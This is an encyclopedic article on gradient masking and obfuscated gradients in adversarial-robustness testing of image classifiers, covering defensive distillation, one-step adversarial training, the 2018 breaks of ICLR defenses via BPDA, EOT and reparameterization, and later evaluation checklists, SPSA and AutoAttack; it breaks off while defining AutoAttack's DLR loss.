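# Obfuscated gradients and gradient masking in tests of adversarial robustness

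## Before 2018: gradient attacks and the first defenses that hid the gradient

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. The change is usually too small for a person to see. Ordinary image classifiers are highly vulnerable to adversarial examples, and researchers have proposed many defenses. They test a defense by attacking it, and most attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the model's error fastest. Some defenses make this gradient useless without eliminating the adversarial examples, so the attack fails and the defense looks robust when it is not. This is called gradient masking. When it follows necessarily from how the defense works, it is usually called obfuscated gradients.

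An attacker without limits could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, so tests set a perturbation budget, written ε. Here, ε is usually the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Tests also state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and the defense. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or works on a substitute model, since adversarial examples for one model often fool another. Using examples made on one model to attack another is called a transfer attack.

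### Attacks as a search for higher loss

The simplest gradient attack came out of an argument about linear models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the most damaging choice is to move every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The output then shifts by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of pixels although no single pixel changes noticeably. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

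x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs only one gradient computation. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, it raised one undefended network's error rate to 89.4% at a budget of 0.25.

One long step is a crude way to climb a curved surface. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

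xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the operation Π moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated both methods as attempts to find the permitted change that gives the highest loss. To test how well PGD does this, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points of much higher loss that such a search would not find.

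### What a failed attack shows

A model's true robustness depends on every permitted change to an image, but an attack tries only some of them. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack is evidence of robustness only if it would probably have found an adversarial example had one existed.

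*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates gradient masking with a simple example, in which a function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before the image reaches an undefended classifier. The images look the same, and the classifier is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. A gradient attack therefore gets no information about how to change the image and does not move from its starting point.

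*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that produce a model which "does not have useful gradients", for instance by using a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Goodfellow later explained that a gradient can be useless because it is too small, is too noisy, or points in the wrong direction.

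Papernot and his co-authors also showed that hiding a model's gradient does not protect it, because an attacker can succeed without using that gradient. Their attacker could only submit images and read the labels. The attacker trained a substitute network on a small set of images labeled by the target, generated new images by shifting the existing ones in the directions that most changed the substitute's output, got the target's labels for them, and trained again. The attacker then ran FGSM on the substitute, whose gradients were intact, and sent the resulting images to the target. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of these images.

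### Defensive distillation

The best-known early defense to fail in this way was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had introduced. It changes the last step of a classifier. A network first computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

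pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and labels the training images with its probabilities. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture on those labels, at the same temperature, and sets its temperature back to 1 for use.

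The designers tested an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, with a limit of 112 altered features. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. The designers took this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input. They supported this reading with a derivation showing that a higher temperature shrinks the gradient for fixed logits.

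During training, the softmax divides each logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to bring the probabilities close to the labels. At test time, the softmax no longer divides by 100, but the logits are still large.

Multiplying the logits by a large constant can make the computed gradient vanish without moving the decision boundary. With the usual cross-entropy loss, L = −log p for the correct class, the gradient at the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the true label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). If there are two classes and the correct one leads by a logit gap of 1, the wrong class has probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and the gradient entries are −0.27 for the correct class and +0.27 for the wrong one. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the wrong class's probability to about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4×10⁻⁴⁴. The smallest normal number in 32-bit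 arithmetic is about 10⁻³⁸, and much hardware replaces anything smaller with zero. The correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, so its gradient entry is also zero. The gradient at each pixel is a product that contains these entries, so it vanishes too. The decision boundary stays in place because it is where the two logits are equal, and they remain equal there when both are multiplied by 100. Any change to the image that carried it across the boundary before still does so.

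Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed on MNIST that distillation enlarges the logits. The summed size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. To repair the type of attack that distillation's designers had used, they divided the logits by the temperature before the softmax and made two minor changes to how the attack picks pixels. The modified attack reached the attacker's chosen class on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. The comparison slightly favors the attack on the distilled network, because they had tuned it for distillation, but it still strongly suggests that distillation had not made the network harder to fool.

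A month later, Carlini and Wagner published a more general attack on distillation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which appeared at a security conference in 2017. They built their attacks around the difference between the logit of the target class and the largest of the others, which has a usable slope however large the logits are. The attacks succeeded on every image they tried, for both distilled and ordinary networks. Distilled networks required somewhat larger changes to the image, with the average Euclidean distance rising from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, temperature was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found, while the success of the older attack fell steeply over the same range. Examples that an ordinary network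 misclassified with high confidence also fooled the distilled one, at a rate that reached 100% as the required confidence rose.

Papernot and McDaniel had reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defense also stops FGSM. Saturation explains part of this, since FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and a gradient of zero gives it no direction. But dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. FGSM examples that Papernot and colleagues computed on an undistilled substitute still fooled the distilled model at every temperature tested. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the designers accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant. Saturation also occurs without distillation, and researchers later found it in classifiers that read ballots.

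Carlini and Wagner concluded from this episode that the designer of a defense should find out why an attack fails. Here the attack failed for a superficial reason, and one division was nearly enough to fix it.

### One-step adversarial training

Adversarial training is a more direct defense: attack the model while it trains, and train it to classify the results correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum,

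min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the change to the image and E for the average over the data. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so an attack has to approximate it. FGSM is the cheap choice, and cost matters on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network on ImageNet with a one-step attack and found that it resisted one-step attacks. Multi-step attacks still broke it, but these transferred less well between models, so the network seemed safe from an attacker without access to it.

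Signs of trouble appeared as early as 2014, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used one-step adversarial training on MNIST. Their trained network misclassified 17.9% of the adversarial examples made on itself and 19.6% of those made on an ordinary network. An attacker with full access should do better than one without, so even this small reversal is suspicious. Papernot and colleagues saw a much larger reversal on a network trained at a budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, the direct attack succeeded on 10.12% of images and the attack through a substitute network succeeded on 38.54%. When they raised the training budget to 0.3, the rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, and they concluded that training against larger changes does prevent the black-box attack. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a substitute attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness.

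Kurakin and his co-authors had also noticed an effect they called label leaking, in which the trained model was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They attributed it to the attack's use of the correct label, which leaves regularities that a model can exploit. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack does not use the correct label. It offers a different explanation, that over a range of small budgets, a step along the gradient of such a model slightly lowers the loss and so makes the image easier to classify.

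Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave the full diagnosis in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. When a one-step attack is used to approximate the inner maximum, training can reach a low loss in two ways. The model may become robust, so that no permitted change raises the loss much. Or its loss may bend sharply close to each image, so that the gradient there points away from the damaging changes and the one-step attack lands on a harmless point. The training procedure doesn't favor robustness over this second outcome, because the weights being trained also determine how effective the attack is.

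They tested this on the ImageNet network that Kurakin and his co-authors had trained, a version of Google's Inception v3. The one-step attack targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. In the version with a random start, the attacker took a random step that used half the budget, then computed the gradient at the new point. All attacks used a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, after one-step adversarial training |
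|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random start, then one step, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The white-box one-step attack barely reduced the trained network's accuracy. Adversarial examples made on a different, undefended network caused more errors, and adding a random step before the gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%. This attack also caused more errors than one that took two gradient steps. Near the original image, a random direction was therefore a better first step than the trained network's gradient.

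The gradient of the trained network was larger on average than that of the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so the problem was the direction of the trained network's gradient, not saturation as in distillation. Tramèr and colleagues compared the change made by a one-step attack with the change made by a multi-step attack. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one, and rescaling the logits would not fix this mismatch.

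Adding the random step to training does not help much either. A network they trained this way on MNIST kept more than 90% accuracy against the random-start attack but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. They proposed instead to take some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the model being trained cannot influence. This reduced the masking and improved resistance to transferred attacks, but the networks remained vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also reports severe gradient masking after one-step training on ImageNet, and similar problems on smaller datasets at large perturbation budgets.

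Training against PGD itself held up better. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. These accuracies are much lower than those originally claimed for distillation, but the white-box attack did more damage than the transfer attacks, as expected when the attacker knows more about the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) later distinguished masking that a model learns during training, as when it is trained on one-step attacks, from masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable. They divided the second kind into shattered, stochastic, and exploding or vanishing gradients.

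## 2018: nine published defenses and the three techniques that tested them

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 13 papers on defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses that were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. The others had proofs, except for ensemble adversarial training, whose designers had claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these almost completely and the seventh partially.

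For each defense, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first reproduced the original result with the original attack, then designed a new attack based on how the defense worked. The attacker knew the network, its weights and the defense. If the defense used random numbers, the attacker knew their distribution but not the values drawn. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 images and required a particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder. The perturbation limit was usually 0.031, or 8/256. They showed the results to the designers of the defenses and published their code.

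Athalye and colleagues sorted the faults they found into three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense is numerically unstable or contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time, so each computed gradient reflects only one set of those choices. Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defense feeds the output of one network computation into the next many times. The gradient is then a product of many factors and can grow or shrink until it is useless. They had a technique for each kind, but the one for shattered gradients was also useful against the other two.

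### A differentiable stand-in on the backward pass

Most of the seven defenses put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the system computes f(g(x)). Typically, the preprocessor should remove the attacker's changes and otherwise leave the picture alone, which means that its output is close to its input: g(x) ≈ x. An attacker can exploit this. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is the gradient of f at the point g(x), multiplied by the derivative of g at x. If g rounds pixels, the second factor is zero almost everywhere. But a function that returned its input unchanged would have a derivative of 1, and g is nearly such a function, so the attacker uses 1 instead:

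∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker runs the current image x̂ through the real preprocessor and the classifier, and computes the gradient back as far as the classifier's input. The attacker then uses this gradient to update x̂ directly, as if the preprocessor were not there, and repeats from the new image. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the direction is accurate enough for the attack to work. Athalye and colleagues called the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). This simple version amounts to the straight-through estimator, an older method for estimating gradients through discrete operations.

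The attacker has to keep the real preprocessor, g, in the forward pass. Removing it there too would make this an ordinary attack on the undefended classifier, which wouldn't account for g undoing the attacker's changes. With g in place, the loss depends on the defended system's output, so the search continues until the image fools the classifier after preprocessing.

The difference was large for PixelDefend, where replacing the preprocessor on both passes did not work at all. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) had argued that most adversarial examples would be very improbable in the training data. They trained a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from those before it, on clean images. Their defense goes through an incoming image one color value at a time, moves each value to the most probable one within a fixed distance, and passes the result to the classifier.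 A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so this takes 3,072 sequential steps. They dismissed an attack on the complete system because differentiating through so many steps takes a lot of computation and the gradient vanishes.

BPDA avoids the chain. At a budget of 0.031, it reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network protected by PixelDefend from the claimed 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust. The test used PixelCNN++, a closely related model, because a trained copy was available.

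If a component's output does not resemble its input, the attacker needs a different stand-in. The general form of BPDA allows any differentiable approximation of the component. The attacker runs the real component on the forward pass and differentiates the stand-in on the backward pass. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) proposed one such component to break the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had blamed for adversarial examples. The defense replaces each pixel value x with a row of ones and zeros, in which entry k is 1 if x is greater than k/l, where l is the number of levels. With 10 levels, a pixel of 0.66 exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, and becomes 1111110000. A pixel of 0.67 has the same code, so the true derivative is zero.

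As a stand-in, Athalye and colleagues used a ramp for each level:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For a pixel of 0.66, the ten ramps have the values 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these up recovers the encoding. (The paper prints this as rounding down, evidently by mistake, since that would give only zeros.) The first six ramps have a slope of 1 at this point and the last four a slope of 0, so the gradient reaches the pixel only through the first six levels. This approximation is crude because, for example, raising the pixel past 0.7 would switch on the seventh level, but that level contributes nothing to the gradient.

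Buckman and his co-authors had built their own attack on the discrete codes, and the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against it. It kept only 1% against BPDA at a budget of 0.015, and 0% at 0.031. Buckman's team had also used their attack for adversarial training, with seven steps per example, and reported 79.16% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure, at about 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no encoding, kept 47% at the same budget. The encoding had therefore made adversarial training less effective, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

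Dhillon and Carlini (2020) warned in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that an attack that uses BPDA carelessly often does worse than one without it, because BPDA follows an approximate gradient.

### Averaging over a defense's random choices

A randomized defense applies a transformation t to the image, drawn from some distribution T. The gradient for one draw shows how to fool the classifier under that draw, but the next one will be different. The attacker should therefore raise the average loss over all draws. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had developed with other co-authors in 2017, uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

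∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

The attacker draws k new transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each, and moves the image in the direction of the average gradient.

This was enough to defeat the defense that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed for ImageNet classifiers in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. The defense enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then adds a random arrangement of black borders to bring it to 331 × 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. The designers wrote that an attack on all of them at once would be "computationally impossible" and might not even converge. In their strongest test, which used 21 fixed patterns, a one-step attack left the Inception-v3 network with 32.8% accuracy, and a multi-step attack using Carlini and Wagner's method left it with 62.9%. They argued that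 multi-step attacks overfit to the patterns they are computed on.

That explanation is plausible, but it points to a weakness of the test. An attacker who keeps drawing new patterns has no fixed set to overfit, and a modest sample gives a usable estimate of the average without covering all 12,528. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 (about 0.039) used for the 32.8% figure. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten runs.

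Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, recommended defenses that are both random and impossible to differentiate. They tested five ways of altering an image before classification: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of color levels, JPEG compression, total variance minimization, and image quilting. Total variance minimization discards a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs, picking each at random from the ten most similar in a database of a million. The best of the five kept more than 60% accuracy at the smallest budget tested.

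Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against color reduction and JPEG compression, and both techniques against the last two methods. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defense at that same budget. Athalye and colleagues wrote that they had attacked every defense under its designers' own assumptions, but this is doubtful here because the attacker in Guo and colleagues' experiments knew the network but not the transformation. Guo and colleagues had also argued that a good transformation would be hard to attack even for someone who knew it, and the new attack refutes that. They later told Athalye and colleagues that quilting may hold up better if the attacker does not know exactly how it works.

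The evidence on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) needs a correction. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) added randomness to an already trained network. In each layer, the defense makes r random draws from the activations (the numbers the layer passes on), with larger activations more likely to be drawn. Activations that are never drawn become zero. The others are divided by their probability of being drawn at least once, 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, where p is the chance in a single draw, so that each activation keeps its value on average.

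Athalye and colleagues reported that averaging ten gradients per step reduced SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They criticized its designers for testing it only with one-step attacks. The published SAP paper does include a multi-step attack, which also averages ten gradients per step. At a budget of 4/255, that attack left SAP with 76.7% accuracy, while adversarial examples made on the same network without pruning reduced it to 50.8%. The attack's poor gradients had missed adversarial examples that still existed. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the gap between the two results to the noise and heavy computation involved in taking gradients through the pruning.

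Two years later, Dhillon and Carlini found that the 2018 test had used a faulty copy of SAP, which left out the step of averaging the output over many runs. The copy had to make twice the prescribed number of draws to bring accuracy on clean images back to about 83%, so it pruned less. The attack usually failed against the correct version. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it reached the attacker's chosen class on fewer than half of the images, while adversarial examples transferred from the unpruned network did so on 70%. This suggested using BPDA, with the pruning kept in the forward pass and left out of the backward pass. Accuracy then fell to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031. SAP is therefore as weak as the 2018 study had said, but the attack in that study did not show it. The mistake was found only because both groups had released their code.

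### Searching among images that the defense leaves alone

The third technique, reparameterization, is for preprocessors that run a long optimization of their own. Instead of searching over images x, the attacker writes x = h(z) and searches over z, choosing the function h so that

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The preprocessor g then leaves every image from h unchanged, so the defended system f(g(h(z))) reduces to f(h(z)) and the attacker does not need to differentiate through g.

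Athalye and colleagues applied this to Defense-GAN, a defense by Samangouei and co-authors. Defense-GAN uses a generator G, taken from a generative adversarial network (GAN), that turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. Given an incoming image x, it uses gradient descent from several random starting points to find the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, and classifies G(z) instead. The generator is meant to produce only natural-looking images, so the attacker's changes should not survive. The designers had tested the defense with an attack that differentiated through every step of this search. Even with no limit on the size of the change, that attack succeeded less than 5% of the time against the strongest version of Defense-GAN.

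The obvious choice for h is the generator itself. The attack looks for a z that makes the following sum small:

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong, and c sets the balance between them. The attacker differentiates through the generator only once per step, so the gradients don't vanish or explode. The attack succeeded on every image and took less than a minute for each. The average change was 0.0027 on a per-pixel Euclidean measure, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, so a defense that replaced each input with the closest generated image would fail even if it always found the closest one.

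Given an image that came from the generator, Defense-GAN's search ends at a slightly different one, and this shift is often enough to undo the attack. Much of the system's remaining robustness therefore seems to come from errors in its search. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system using BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 55% at a budget of 0.0051. That budget is more than twice the average change that fools an undefended classifier.

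In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues named Defense-GAN as a challenge for others. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) solved it in a 2019 revision. Its attack also searched among generated images, but for one that the classifier would get wrong on average when random noise was added, which made the image more likely to still fool the classifier after a small shift. This combination of reparameterization and EOT reduced accuracy to 3% at the same budget, and to 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's designers had recommended.

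### The detector and the two defenses without the fault

One of the seven papers did not propose a defense at all. Xingjun Ma and colleagues had studied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how an image's distances to its nearest neighbors are spread:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbor in a batch of clean images, measured inside the network. They found that LID was higher for adversarial examples and trained a simple classifier to detect them from it. They told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended LID as a defense, but they had argued that it was hard to evade because an attack that tried both to fool the network and to lower the LID never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attributed the attack's failure to the gradient, which accounts only for the current nearest neighbors, although these change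 as the attack alters the image.

The attack ignored the detector and produced adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified images. The study reports the remaining accuracy as 2% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 in one place and 5% at 0.031 in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a larger limit cannot raise accuracy, but the detector is ineffective by either figure.

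The table shows results for all nine papers, including later corrections. The perturbation budget is 0.031 per pixel, except for the input transformations and Defense-GAN (about 0.005 on a Euclidean measure) and cascade adversarial training (0.015 per pixel).

| Defense | Fault in the gradient | What overcame it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, stochastic or both | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
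| LID detector | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | BPDA (2020) | 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA (2018) | 55% |
| | | Reparameterization with EOT (2019) | 3% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | | 16% |

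Athalye and colleagues gave two reasons for concluding that the PGD adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not mask gradients. First, the designers had already run tests that would reveal the usual signs of masking. Second, ordinary multi-step attacks succeeded against the network on some images, about as often as the designers had said they would, which suggests that the gradient was working. Athalye and colleagues added that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training on one kind of change, such as changes limited per pixel, gives only limited protection against others.

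Cascade adversarial training, by Na and co-authors, trains a network to give similar logits for clean and attacked versions of an image. Its accuracy was only 16% at a budget of 0.015, where PGD adversarial training keeps more than 70%. Na and co-authors had tested it with a strong attack and reported this low figure themselves, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce it.

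## 2018 to 2022: tests for masked gradients and what they miss

Seven of the nine defenses had obfuscated gradients, and most of the attacks that exposed this were tailored to each defense, which takes time and skill. Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients, which are results that should not occur when attacks are working properly. Researchers can look for these signs by comparing ordinary attacks.

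### The five warning signs

A one-step attack should not succeed more often than an iterative one, which can adjust its direction at each step. If it does, the iterative attack is probably stuck at a point where following the gradient no longer raises the loss.

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, because the white-box attacker has the same information and more. When it does, that suggests the gradients are masked. One-step black-box attacks had beaten one-step white-box attacks on the ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks.

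Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. An image has thousands of pixel values, so drawing 100,000 random points within the budget searches them very inefficiently, and following a useful gradient should work much better.

The other two signs concern the perturbation budget. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a much larger budget should make the attack succeed much more often. With no limit, the attack should succeed on every image, since the attacker could replace it with a picture of something else. The unlimited attack in the Defense-GAN paper nearly always failed, so the attack must have been faulty.

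Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these signs might not cover every case. All but one come from comparing different attacks, or the same attack at different budgets, so a defense that weakens every attack to a similar degree may show none of them.

### The 2019 checklist

A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded the signs into a checklist for testing defenses. The group included Papernot and Mądry, who had designed defenses, and people who had broken them.

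To compare white-box and black-box attacks, the checklist recommends at least one attack that uses only the model's output scores and one that uses only its labels. It also recommends a transfer attack from a substitute model as similar to the defended model as possible, using examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. If any of these attacks succeeds on images where the white-box attack fails, the tester should examine those images to find out why.

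For a randomized defense, the tester first holds the random numbers constant. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty and needs repair. Once it works, the tester gradually restores the randomness, checks that the attack's success rate falls, and averages gradients over many random draws, as EOT does. If a component has no useful derivative, the tester can write a differentiable version of it or use BPDA.

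The tester should also double the number of iterations. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not converged. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at a budget of 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, although an attack on one defense needed a million. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries to the model.

A plot of accuracy against budget can reveal several faults. It should include budgets large enough for accuracy to reach zero. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy is still better than guessing at that budget, the attack is failing.

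Finally, the checklist asks for results on each image. Suppose one attack fools the first 50 of 100 images and another fools the other 50. Each attack on its own leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both leaves 0%. The right figure is therefore

mean over images of [ min over attacks of correct(image, attack) ]

where "correct" is 1 if the model still gives the right label and 0 if it does not. Taking the minimum after averaging would give 50% here. Results per image can also reveal a black-box attack that succeeds on images the white-box attack missed, even when the white-box attack is better on average.

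Carlini and colleagues warned that the items on their list were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expected some useless defenses to pass every check, and noted that some of the strongest defenses, including Mądry's adversarial training, had not gone through all of them. They told readers to consider each item in light of the particular defense rather than follow the list mechanically.

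### Estimating a slope from outputs

One of the gradient-free attacks on the checklist is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimization method from 1992. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, adapted it to test defenses. The attacker picks a random direction v by assigning +1 or −1 to every pixel value, moves the image a small distance δ along v and then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the two outputs. Averaging over n directions gives an estimate of the slope:

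g = (1/n) · Σᵢ vᵢ · [ f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ) ] / (2δ)

Here f is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so f is negative when the model is wrong. The attacker moves the input a small step in the direction opposite to g to reduce f, brings the input back within the perturbation budget if the step took it outside, and repeats.

To see why this works, suppose f is linear with slope wⱼ at pixel value j. The bracket divided by 2δ is then the sum of all the slopes, each multiplied by its +1 or −1. Multiplying this sum by v's entry for j gives wⱼ plus the other slopes with random signs. Averaging over many directions cancels the other slopes, but slowly. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 color values, an average over 256 directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.28 with the true gradient of a linear function.

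SPSA can succeed where an exact gradient fails because it measures how the output changes over a finite distance. Rounding pixels removes the gradient, but two images more than one rounding level apart still give different outputs. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to reduce PixelDefend to below 10% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA. The two attacks are very different and gave nearly the same result, so neither figure is likely to be an artifact of the method.

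SPSA fails if the outputs carry too little information. A model that returns only labels, or rounds its scores heavily, may give the same output for both images, which makes the estimated slope zero. Randomness is also a problem because the two outputs can differ by chance alone. Carlini and colleagues named randomized models as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. They also found SPSA's many settings hard to tune.

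Uesato and colleagues defined obscurity as the gap between the highest loss that permitted changes to an input can cause and the loss that a particular attack reaches. This gap is usually impossible to compute because the highest loss is unknown, but they argued that it is easier to reason about in advance than robustness itself.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could produce poor evaluations. They blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without tuning for each defense, and built AutoAttack to provide one. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

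Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget, and the attack checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the highest loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

One version of Auto-PGD uses the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the logits are large, as it did with defensive distillation. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

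DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

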